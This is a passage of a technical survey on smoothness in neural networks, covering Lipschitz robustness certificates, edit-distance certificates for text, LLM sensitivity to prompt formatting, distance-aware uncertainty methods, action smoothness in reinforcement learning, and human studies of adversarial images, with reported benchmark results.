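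A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful robustness certificate. Even a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of only around 10⁻²⁶³, while the smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The certificate therefore covers no input other than the original text.

The largest activation was nevertheless only 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's. Newhouse and colleagues measured it on a batch of 393,000 tokens of ordinary text, whereas the bound has to cover the worst case at every layer. With a norm limit of 16, the two weight matrices of a fully connected block can enlarge a signal 16 × 16/1.1289 = 227 times. Averaging with the residual path reduces this to about 10 times, so twelve such blocks could enlarge activations by a factor of 10¹². The bound for attention grows with the product of two activation norms, so each attention layer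 squares this worst-case growth.

The small activations suggest that the bound is far too loose, but they do not measure the model's true sensitivity, because a small activation can still change sharply when the input changes slightly. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1 but has a slope of up to 1,000.

Even the bound of 10 guarantees little about the model's word choice. If a token is replaced with another whose list of numbers differs by a root mean square of 1, the bound allows the model's scores to change by a root mean square of up to 10. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a single score could then change by more than 2,000 if the others stay the same.

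### Stable training and robust predictions

The clearest benefit in these experiments is stable training. Limiting the weights let Newhouse and colleagues train a large transformer without the normalisation layers and other safeguards that such models usually need. The same architecture diverged without the limit. Kim and colleagues likewise trained an 18-layer model with distance-based attention at a learning rate that failed for a 12-layer model with dot-product attention.

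Limiting sensitivity to inputs helps training because a change to an early layer's weights alters the input to all later layers. If the later layers cannot amplify that change much, a training step is less likely to disrupt the whole network.

Stable training is not evidence of robustness, because it depends on how the loss responds to small weight updates, while robustness depends on how far an input is from the nearest decision boundary. Neither group tested its language models with adversarial attacks. Newhouse and colleagues attacked only their small CIFAR-10 networks.

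### Penalising the attention Jacobian

A penalty can also reduce attention's local steepness without changing the architecture. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the Jacobian of one attention head by

‖W_V‖·(‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖·m),

where X contains the tokens, P the attention weights, and W_V and A the head's weight matrices. The last factor, m, is the softmax's largest local Lipschitz constant over all tokens. For a token whose two largest attention weights are p₁ and p₂, this constant is at most

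g = p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂).

If a token divides its attention equally between two others, g is 0.5, its maximum. If it gives one token a weight of 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, g is 0.03. If it spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, g is 0.01. Attention is therefore most sensitive when it is split among a few tokens.

The JaSMin penalty adds up the logarithms of the largest g in each attention head. This pushes attention towards either a single token or an even spread. A variant divides g by the corresponding value for the k-th largest weight, which favours an even spread. The table shows accuracies for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, averaged over three runs. Both attacks used l-infinity changes of up to 2/255.

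| Training | Clean | Four-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.1 | 27.5 | 2.1 |
| JaSMin | 88.8 | 32.6 | 3.6 |
| JaSMin, variant with k = 10 | 91.1 | 30.3 | 2.5 |

JaSMin considerably lowered the Jacobian norm of the whole model, but the models still misclassified more than 96% of images under AutoAttack. On Imagenette, the variant raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 6.9% to as much as 12.0%. The larger gains against the weaker attack may partly come from gradient masking, because a softmax close to either extreme also produces very small gradients.

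Yudin and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The variant does not work directly for language models that predict the next token, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier ones. The first k − 1 tokens so have fewer than k attention weights, which makes the penalty infinite.

### What counts as a small change to a text

The smallest possible change to a text is one character, whereas an image can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a learned list of numbers, so one can measure distances between embeddings. But nearly all points in the embedding space correspond to no token. A certificate in this space covers a word swap only if the new word's embedding lies within the certified radius. Because of the flat regions in activation space, a model's output may also barely change when an embedding shifts slightly, yet change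 a lot when a word is replaced.

Adversarial training can use embeddings too. The gradient directly gives a harmful direction in which to move them, whereas finding the worst replacement words means searching a huge number of combinations. However, the model then trains partly on embeddings that no text can produce. Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, cite work by Xhonneux and co-workers on adversarial training and object that such methods need labelled data and a lot of computation.

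Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is an alternative that counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Inserting a letter at the start of a sentence is a single edit, but it shifts every later character by one position, so a norm that compares the two sentences position by position would give a large distance.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) derives Lipschitz constants of convolutional text classifiers with respect to edit distance and uses them to train 1-Lipschitz classifiers. Convolutions suit this task because each output depends on a short window of text, so one edit changes only the few outputs whose windows contain it and at most shifts the rest.

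The LipsLev method certifies a text in one run of the network and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. On AG-News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, 38.80% of texts were correctly classified and certified against any single edit, and 13.93% against any two edits. These guarantees cover little more than a typing error, and they apply to small classifiers, not to language models.

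Randomised smoothing can certify a wider range of models against edits. Suppose that a classifier votes over many copies of a text, each with 90% of its tokens removed at random. If an attacker replaces r tokens, a copy is unaffected when all r are among those removed, which happens with probability 0.9^r. Each label's share of the vote can therefore change by at most 1 − 0.9^r. If the top two labels have 95% and 5% of the vote, five replacements cannot change the result. However, the classifier has to recognise the text from a tenth of its tokens.

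*CERT-ED* (2024) proves a similar certificate for any mix of edits. For a given number of edits, the worst case is all substitutions, so the algorithm only needs to check that case.

### Typing errors, formatting and rewording

Zhou and colleagues studied random edits like the accidental ones in everyday prompts, rather than the worst-case edits that certificates cover. They tested three open language models with seven to eight billion parameters on classification tasks, using two kinds of changes that preserve the prompt's meaning. Format changes altered the layout, and text changes added typing errors, invisible characters or markup. Each task had 200 examples, with 200 altered versions of each.

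To correct for the changes, they also trained a simple linear model to predict how the changes shift the language model's scores on average, then subtracted the predicted shift. The table shows average percentage changes in accuracy and how much of the loss the correction recovered.

| Model | Change to prompt | Accuracy lost | Loss recovered | Effect of correction on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
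| Llama 3.1 | Format | 26.2% | 20.1% | −4.9% |
| Olmo 3 | Format | 16.7% | 67.8% | −3.7% |
| Qwen 3 | Format | 17.9% | 93.4% | −2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | Text | 21.3% | 66.4% | −16.4% |
| Olmo 3 | Text | 26.9% | 51.1% | −12.8% |
| Qwen 3 | Text | 2.8% | 55.2% | −1.1% |

The losses are larger than would be typical, because Zhou and colleagues selected tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1%. Still, the models were sensitive to details that a reader would ignore. In a preliminary test, text changes also lowered Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 34 points.

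Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small Lipschitz constant does not ensure robustness on its own. In their analysis, random noise shifts a score's average and adds scatter around it. They argue that a smaller constant reduces the scatter but not the shift. However, if a score has a Lipschitz constant γ and the noise never exceeds a size s, neither the score nor its average can move by more than γs, so a small enough constant limits both the shift and the scatter. Their experiments do show that correcting a measured shift can help when no useful bound exists, which is the case for current language models.

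Models that reason step by step before answering may depend less on wording. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, gave four models the same questions with many different prompts. They measured how much the answers varied on a scale where 0 means that all answers agree. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the results were:

| Model | Correct answers | Variation across prompts |
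|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 14.2% | 0.475 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 45.8% | 0.366 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 64.8% | 0.158 |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 77.2% | 0.097 |

Correct answers must agree with each other, which explains part of this pattern. But Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to use 1 to 16 reasoning steps, and the answers varied less as the number of steps increased, until the effect levelled off.

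Their explanation assumes that each reasoning step is Lipschitz, with a constant γ below 1 for the previous step's result and a constant C for the prompt. After K steps, a change of size δ in the prompt moves the result by at most

(Aγᴷ + C(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ))·δ,

where A is the sensitivity of the first step. They infer that longer reasoning reduces the effect of the prompt. But the first step starts from the same state for both prompts, so A cannot exceed C, and the bound then rises with K. The assumption of smooth steps therefore does not explain the measured decline.

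Larger models also cope better with some unusual word orders. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on text whose words they had rearranged by a fixed rule, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. One such rule raised perplexity by 21.8% for a Qwen 2.5 model with half a billion parameters and by 17.0% for one with 14 billion. Random rearrangement, from which the original order could not be recovered, raised perplexity more for the larger model (39.3%) than for the smaller one (33.6%). Because the models were trained on the rearranged text, these figures measure how well they learn an altered language, not how they react to an unexpected change in a prompt.

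## Experiments on predictability

Researchers test each of the three meanings of predictability with a different kind of network. They use generative models to study behaviour between known points, classifiers to study uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, and robot controllers to study steadiness over time.

### Between known points

The direct test for a generative model is interpolation: decoding points on the line between the latent codes of two real examples. Image generators made this test popular. StyleGAN, which Karras and co-workers at Nvidia introduced in 2018, came with a measure of how much the picture changes for a tiny step in latent space. Its successor, StyleGAN2, added a path-length penalty to the training loss:

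(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²,

where J is the Jacobian of the image with respect to the latent code, y is an image of random noise, and a is the running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. The penalty is zero when a step of a given size changes the pixels by the same amount everywhere. It therefore discourages steps that change too little as well as steps that change too much. Because a follows the current average, the penalty evens out the slope but does not push it towards a low value.

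Variational autoencoders, which date from 2013, get their smoothness from noise. Training adds noise to each code before decoding it, and a second term in the loss keeps the codes near the origin, so the encoder cannot escape the noise by spreading them out. If the noise has a small standard deviation σ and the decoder g is nearly linear over that distance, the average reconstruction error is about

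‖x − g(z)‖² + σ²‖J‖²,

where z is the code without noise and ‖J‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the decoder's Jacobian. The noise thus acts as a gradient penalty with respect to the code. Later versions added explicit penalties. In 2020, for example, Chen and co-workers pushed JᵀJ towards a multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the decoder stretch all directions equally.

*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (May 2026) applies the same idea to text. An encoder turns GPT-2's internal representations into latent codes, a diffusion model learns to generate these codes, and a decoder turns them into words. Earlier systems froze the encoder before training the diffusion model, while this one trains all three together and adds noise to the decoder's input.

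The interpolation test compared four latent spaces on the same pairs of texts. A separate language model scored the fluency of each decoded text by its perplexity. All four reproduced the real texts at the ends of each interpolation well but differed in the middle, where the codes are farthest from real data. The last two columns below describe newly generated text. Mauve measures how closely this text resembles real text, with 100 for a perfect match.

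| Latent space | Fluency between real texts | Perplexity of generated text | Mauve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 representations | Worst | 149.7 | 36.6 |
| Trained encoder, then frozen | Better | 152.3 | 34.0 |
| Encoder with explicit smoothing | Slightly better still | 98.5 | 53.4 |
| Jointly trained encoder | Best | 66.3 | 89.1 |

The peak perplexity in the jointly trained space was about a third of that in the frozen one. The comparison is well controlled because the two spaces differ only in whether the diffusion model's gradient reaches the encoder. But nobody measured a Lipschitz constant in either space, so the result is about fluency, not slope. Fluency along the path is also only a rough predictor of the quality of generated text. The frozen encoder gave more fluent paths than unmodified GPT-2 representations, but the quality of its generated text was no better.

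Low perplexity can be a sign of failure. Raising the decoder noise from 0.1 to 3 lowered the perplexity of generated text from 702 to 66. At a noise level of 4, perplexity fell further to 38, but Mauve dropped from 89.1 to 0.4 and a measure of word variety fell by half. Perplexity was low because the model was producing repetitive text, which is easy to predict.

Text can be fluent at every point on a path even if its meaning changes abruptly. On a path from a football report to a recipe, a decoder that returned the report for the first 50 points and the recipe for the other 51 would score perfectly, despite the single jump in meaning. So would one that passed through well-written paragraphs about tax law. Some jumps are unavoidable because text consists of separate words, so a test of steady meaning would have to measure their size.

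Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, come closer to such a test with image generators. They move a latent code by a limited l2 distance and use classifiers to count how many concepts, such as the visible features of a bird, switch on or off. Larger moves changed an image classifier's label more often for bird photographs, but moves over the same range almost never changed it for a generator of ten everyday classes. The number of switched concepts also did not fully explain when the label changed, because some concepts matter more to the label than others. The same latent distance can therefore have different effects, even when the generator is continuous. The pairwise loss of Tan and colleagues ties latent distance to a measured quantity, but only to the one score used in training.

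### Feature collapse

A softmax has to divide its probability among the known classes, so a network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify a lorry as a cat. Measuring the lorry's distance from the training data in latent space does not help if the network maps the lorry to the same place as the cats. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem feature collapse.

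Collapse happens because training rewards a network for discarding whatever does not help to separate the training classes. In one example, each input is a pair of numbers that are usually between −2 and 2, and the label depends only on the sign of the first. The input (1, 1000) is very unusual, but a perfectly accurate network can ignore the second number and treat the input like (1, 0). The training data do not determine whether it should. A doctor would want a warning if the second number were a patient's blood value, but the network would be right to ignore it if it were the temperature on a distant planet.

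The lower limit in the bi-Lipschitz condition prevents such collapse, which an upper limit on sensitivity alone would allow. With K₁ = 0.1, the codes for (1, 1000) and (1, 0) must be at least 100 apart, because the inputs are 1000 apart.

### Three distance-aware classifiers

DUQ, the method of van Amersfoort and colleagues, replaces the softmax with distances. Each class c has a centre e_c in latent space, and its score is

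K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c f(x) − e_c‖² / (2nσ²)),

where f(x) is the latent code, W_c a learned matrix, n the number of entries in e_c, and σ a length scale. The score is 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 with distance. If all scores are close to 0, the input is unfamiliar.

Classification alone would pull every training image onto its centre, where the score is flat. DUQ counters this with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the input:

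λ(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

The gradient penalty in DUQ rises when the gradient is too small as well as when it is too large, unlike the penalties used for robustness. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, DUQ with this penalty was confident only near the data. A version that penalised only large gradients was also confident far from any training point, much like a version with no penalty.

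The main experiment trained DUQ on CIFAR-10 and tested whether its uncertainty distinguished CIFAR-10 images from SVHN's house numbers. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DUQ scored 0.861 without the penalty and 0.927 with it. An ordinary network scored 0.906, and an ensemble of five networks scored 0.933. Distances in an unconstrained latent space were thus less useful for detecting unfamiliar images than an ordinary network's confidence. The penalty lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. When the familiar images were clothing and the unfamiliar ones were handwritten digits, the penalty made little difference to the AUROC, and at high strength lowered it.

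The penalty controls the length of only one gradient at each training image. The network can still ignore changes in every direction perpendicular to that gradient, so the penalty does not guarantee a lower limit on distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative for this reason. The method is also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) describes attempts on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet that did not reach reasonable accuracy until spectral normalisation replaced the gradient penalty.

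*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and Padhy, 2020) introduces SNGP, which applies spectral normalisation to residual networks so that they can keep different inputs apart. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. SNGP measures this distance in latent space.

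*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (DDU; Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler method. It trains a residual network with spectral normalisation and an ordinary softmax, then fits one bell-shaped distribution per class to the latent codes of the training images. DDU treats an input as unfamiliar if its code has low density under all of these distributions. The softmax still indicates ambiguity, as with a digit that could be a 3 or an 8. DUQ's distance measure does not separate the two cases, because an ambiguous image between two class centres can be as far from them as an unfamiliar image.

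They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 in a larger residual network, with 25 runs each. The last three columns show AUROC in percent for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from those of another dataset.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.98 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| DUQ | 94.6 | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 96.04 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
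| DDU | 95.97 | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.59 | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU matched the ensemble with a single network. However, it differs from the ordinary network in its latent space and its measure of uncertainty, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from smoothness. In another test, the latent densities of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped in two older architectures but not in a residual network with spectral normalisation. The older networks have no residual connections, which may explain the difference. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that bi-Lipschitz constraints reduce collapse, but attributed most of the effect to the residual connections. Forcing a digit classifier to encode colour, which was irrelevant to its task, made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

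Two later papers, *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024), object to low Lipschitz constants altogether. They point out that the outputs of a function with a small constant cluster tightly around their average, and conclude that a smaller constant makes collapse worse. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. Halving all latent distances halves the constant and tightens the cluster, but leaves familiar and unfamiliar codes just as distinguishable. Collapse depends on the relative distances between codes, which the Lipschitz constant alone does not determine.

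### Detection is not calibration

Detecting a strange image is different from predicting when the classifier will be wrong. A program that recognises fog could flag every foggy photograph without any information about the classifier, which might handle light fog well. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls, which they call calibration. They gradually corrupted the images given to DUQ, SNGP, DDU and several related methods. They also tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted photographs and changing conditions in a driving simulator.

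The methods detected unfamiliar data well but were poorly calibrated under these gradual changes. For some of them, the strength of the smoothness constraint was only weakly related to either detection or calibration. The relationship would probably be closer if preserving distances were the main reason the methods work.

Other remedies can also work poorly on shifted data. Developers often correct a trained model's confidence using a separate set of examples similar to its training data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that these corrections help recent image models on such data and under mild corruption, but can make their calibration worse when the data change severely.

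Smoothness may help with calibration in language models. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, penalised the Jacobians and Hessians of a model's layers while training on standard language tasks. The models became more accurate, better calibrated and less sensitive to masked words, and did better on text from new domains. This penalty sets no lower limit on sensitivity, so calibration on these tasks doesn't seem to require one.

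### Newer benchmarks

The most recent broad comparison gives little support to distance-aware networks. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 methods of estimating uncertainty in a common framework, averaging results over three runs. "Near" datasets contain classes that resemble those in the training data, and "far" datasets contain clearly different images. The credal wrapper combines an ensemble's predictions into a range of probabilities for each class. The figures are AUROC scores.

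| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.918 | 0.952 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

SNGP did worse than the ordinary network in all four columns, and DUQ did worse in the two columns where it has results. DDU did better than the ordinary network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was better at recognising clearly different images but much worse at recognising near-miss classes. The ImageNet networks started from ordinary pretrained weights, which may disadvantage methods that depend on a constrained latent space.

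Hofman and colleagues also used each method to choose which examples a person should label next. On CIFAR-10, DUQ performed almost as well as the ensembles. On a tabular dataset of handwritten letter measurements, DUQ averaged 20% accuracy and SNGP less than 30%, while an ordinary network with randomly chosen examples reached 93%. A poor choice of examples can hardly explain so large a gap, so the DUQ and SNGP networks probably failed to train on that dataset.

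The best methods in the table are ensembles of networks without bi-Lipschitz limits. By contrast, *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024), which builds networks with exact limits of this kind, calls them indispensable for accurate uncertainty estimates. It also notes, correctly, that all members of an ensemble can make the same mistake.

The choice of distance is a more basic difficulty. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) argues that latent distance should reflect differences in meaning between inputs, whereas in practice the constraint uses pixel-by-pixel distance.

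### Steady actions over time

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, or policy, by trial and error. At each moment the policy receives a state, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and outputs an action, such as the force for each motor. Training maximises the total reward, or return. The resulting policies often switch rapidly between large opposite actions, which wears out motors and can be dangerous.

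Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, compare four penalties against this, which differ in what they treat as similar:

- CAPS (2021) penalises the difference between the actions for consecutive states, and between the actions for a state and a randomly disturbed copy of it.
- L2C2 (2022) sets the size of the disturbance by how far the state moves in one step, so it allows faster changes where the robot itself moves fast.
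- Grad-CAPS (2024) penalises changes in the direction of the action. The sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both change by 1 at each step, but only the second reverses, and only the second incurs a penalty.
- ASAP, Kwak and Hwang's own method, adds a second output that predicts the next action from the previous state, and pulls the actual action towards this prediction. It also includes the Grad-CAPS term.

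ASAP treats states as similar if they could have followed the same previous state and action. If random disturbances never exceed s, and each shifts the next state by at most k times its size, any two such states lie within 2ks of each other. The method therefore compares only states that can occur, whereas CAPS and L2C2 use artificial ones.

The table shows results for three simulated walking or hopping robots trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The oscillation score weights each frequency in the actions by its strength, so a lower score means smoother actions.

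| Method | Hopper, return | Hopper, oscillation | Walker, return | Walker, oscillation | Ant, return | Ant, oscillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,902 | 1.709 | 2,654 | 1.764 | 1,434 | 1.497 |
| CAPS | 2,362 | 0.281 | 2,179 | 0.565 | 2,185 | 1.259 |
| L2C2 | 2,345 | 1.344 | 2,014 | 1.686 | 1,393 | 1.459 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,737 | 0.193 | 1,967 | 0.342 | 2,419 | 1.121 |
| ASAP | 2,691 | 0.179 | 3,128 | 0.345 | 2,574 | 1.092 |

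Three of the four penalties greatly reduced oscillation in Hopper and Walker. Their effect on return is less clear. CAPS lowered the return in Hopper by 19% and Grad-CAPS lowered it in Walker by 26%, while ASAP raised it in Walker by 18%. Many of these differences could be due to chance, because the returns vary widely between trials, with standard deviations of roughly 600 to 1,200. Kwak and Hwang suggest that ASAP's lower return in Hopper comes from moments when the robot needs to change its action quickly.

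The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. Across six tasks, ASAP reduced oscillation by 43% on average with PPO but by 28% with SAC, another standard algorithm. With SAC, L2C2 made the actions less smooth in four of the six tasks.

More realistic simulations gave mixed results. A robot arm reaching for a target oscillated 31% less with ASAP, and its average error fell from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. When the arm had to lift a cube, oscillation fell by 60% and the average return hardly changed, but the spread of returns doubled. Kwak and Hwang attribute the wider spread to some training runs in which the penalty limited exploration and the policy learned poorly. All these results come from simulations, so they do not show how much the penalties reduce wear on a real robot.

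The alternative to a penalty is to constrain the policy's architecture. LipsNet (2023) limits the policy's Jacobian, which measures how strongly actions respond to states, and LipsNet++ (2025) adds a filter that removes noise from the incoming states. In Kwak and Hwang's tests with SAC, LipsNet alone did little to steady the actions. Its oscillation score was 0.838 in Hopper and 0.915 in Walker, compared with 0.856 and 0.823 for an ordinary policy. Adding ASAP lowered the scores to 0.381 and 0.485.

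The reason is feedback. Suppose a robot's tilt x becomes 1.5x − a after each step, where a is the corrective action. If the policy chooses a = Lx, its Lipschitz constant is L, and each step multiplies the tilt by 1.5 − L.

| L | Tilt after each step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 times the previous tilt | The robot slowly falls over |
| 1.5 | 0 | It recovers at once |
| 2.4 | −0.9 times the previous tilt | It sways from side to side and gradually settles |
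| 2.6 | −1.1 times the previous tilt | It sways further each time |

The robot falls under the smoothest of these policies. The right amount of sensitivity depends on the robot, so a limit on the policy alone cannot determine it.

### Far from the data

A Lipschitz bound limits how much a network's output can change in proportion to the distance between inputs. It therefore constrains the output tightly near known data and hardly at all far from it, for any kind of predictability.

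For example, a 1-Lipschitz classifier might score "cat" 1 higher than every other label on a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. Changing the image by an l2 distance of d can alter the gap between two scores by at most √2·d. An image has 3,072 numbers, so a typical change of 0.01 in each gives a distance of 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.55. The last column shows the possible lead of "cat" over its closest competitor, and a negative value means that "cat" trails.

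| Typical change per number | Distance | Possible lead of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.22 to 1.78 |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | −2.9 to 4.9 |
| 0.2 | 11.1 | −14.7 to 16.7 |

Smoothness does not make the network less confident on inputs further from its training data. In the first row, the label is certain. In the last row, which could describe a photograph of a lorry, the bound allows the network to reject "cat" by a wide margin or to prefer it by a margin almost 17 times as large as for the real cat.

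More training data narrow the range of possible outputs, because the Lipschitz limit applies from every known point at once. But the number of points needed grows quickly. If the data vary in ten independent ways, halving the distance to the nearest known point takes about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many examples. The range is also wide in the middle of an interpolation path, far from both ends, and for a robot after a hard push. If the push leaves the robot's state 5 away from the nearest training state, a policy with L = 2 can change its command by up to 10.

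Detectors based on the margin have the same limitation. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* uses the fact that an attacker who moves an image by at most ε and changes its label can reach a margin of at most √2·L·ε. If L is a valid bound, rejecting every input with a smaller margin catches all such attacks. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71, so a lorry classified as a cat with a margin of 16.7 passes. The paper makes no claim about changes larger than ε.

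The lower limit in the bi-Lipschitz condition, by contrast, becomes more useful as distance increases. If ten residual blocks together shrink distances to no less than 0.35 times their original size, any training image 11.1 away from the lorry would have a code at least 3.9 away from the lorry's. But a new photograph of a cat may be as far from every training image in pixel space as the lorry is.

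## Comparisons with human perception

The scores for accuracy under attack in earlier sections treat an image's original label as correct after any change within the attacker's limit. This is fair only if people would still give the changed image that label, which researchers have tested by showing such images to people.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while the correct answer stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study the reverse. An invariance adversarial example starts from an input x that the model classifies correctly, and is a changed input x* that meets three conditions:

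1. The model gives x* the same label as x.
2. People give x* a different label. An unrecognisable image does not count.
3. The distance between x and x* is at most ε.

In one case, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but overly invariant models still classify the image as a 3. If the 5 lies within the certified radius of the 3, the certificate guarantees that the model misclassifies the 5.

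The problem arises because distance in pixels is a poor measure of what people see. In an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, replacing the bird with a pineapple is an l2 change of 19. Random noise of the same length is barely noticeable. No single radius suits both changes:

- If the radius is 19 or more, a robust model must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.
- If it is less than 19, the guarantee doesn't cover the noise, and the model may change its answer for no good reason.

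Tramèr and colleagues conclude that training for robustness within a fixed distance cannot prevent both kinds of error. However, a radius that is too large forces errors, whereas one that is too small only leaves the model unprotected against some harmless changes, though it may still classify the changed inputs correctly. Their argument is therefore stronger against large radii than against robustness itself.

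A better distance would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The proof has two parts:

1. Given an aligned distance, keep one labelled example of each class. A new image is always closest to the example from its own class, so copying that example's label gives a perfect classifier.
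2. Given a perfect classifier, set the distance between two images to 0 if they have the same label and to 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

Under this strict definition, a close-up of a black cat must be closer to a white cat on a distant roof than to any dog. A distance that fails this test could still be useful if images a small distance apart reliably had the same label, and the lemma does not rule out such a distance.

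### Forty people and a certified model

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, a program slightly rotated, shifted and resized training images of other classes and searched for one close to the test image. It then altered the test image to resemble that one as closely as the l-infinity limit allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the same limits, trying to change which digit each one showed.

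Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unmodified. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Change | l-infinity limit | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

They then tested a model from other researchers with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 automated images at that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels on only 63%. On the hand-made images it matched people's labels on 12%. A model that never changed its answer would score about the same, since people changed theirs on 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones. The certificate is mathematically correct, but many of the answers it guarantees will stay the same are wrong.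 The 12% figure is close to a worst case, because a person designed those images to change the label.

Other robust models had the same weakness. On the automatically generated images that changed people's answers at radius 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that radius never did. These percentages come from few images, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks for different radii, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one.

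Test accuracy does not reveal this excessive invariance, because a dataset can contain clues that are more robust than the true label. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, and l-infinity changes of 0.4 do not remove this clue. Tramèr and colleagues give a simplified example in which each input consists of two numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the human label. The second is 1 or −1 and nearly always has the same sign as the first in the dataset. A classifier that uses only the second number is accurate and withstands any change up to 0.99, but a change of just over 0.5 to the first number reverses the human label.

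Randomly rotating and shifting the training images weakened such clues and brought the robust networks closer to people, though networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

The experiment also weakens an earlier argument based on the distance between classes. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images with different labels are at least 0.737 apart in the l-infinity norm, which would allow a perfectly accurate classifier with a robust radius of about 0.37. But people gave new labels to images only 0.3 from the originals, so no classifier can classify all such images correctly and be robust at a radius above 0.15.

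### How far this extends beyond MNIST

A limit of 0.4 lets an attacker lighten black pixels to 40% brightness and darken white ones to 60%. At 0.5, an attacker could turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust on two different digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset with models robust to such large changes.

The usual l-infinity limits on changes to photographs are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues cite studies in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, and changes of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain.

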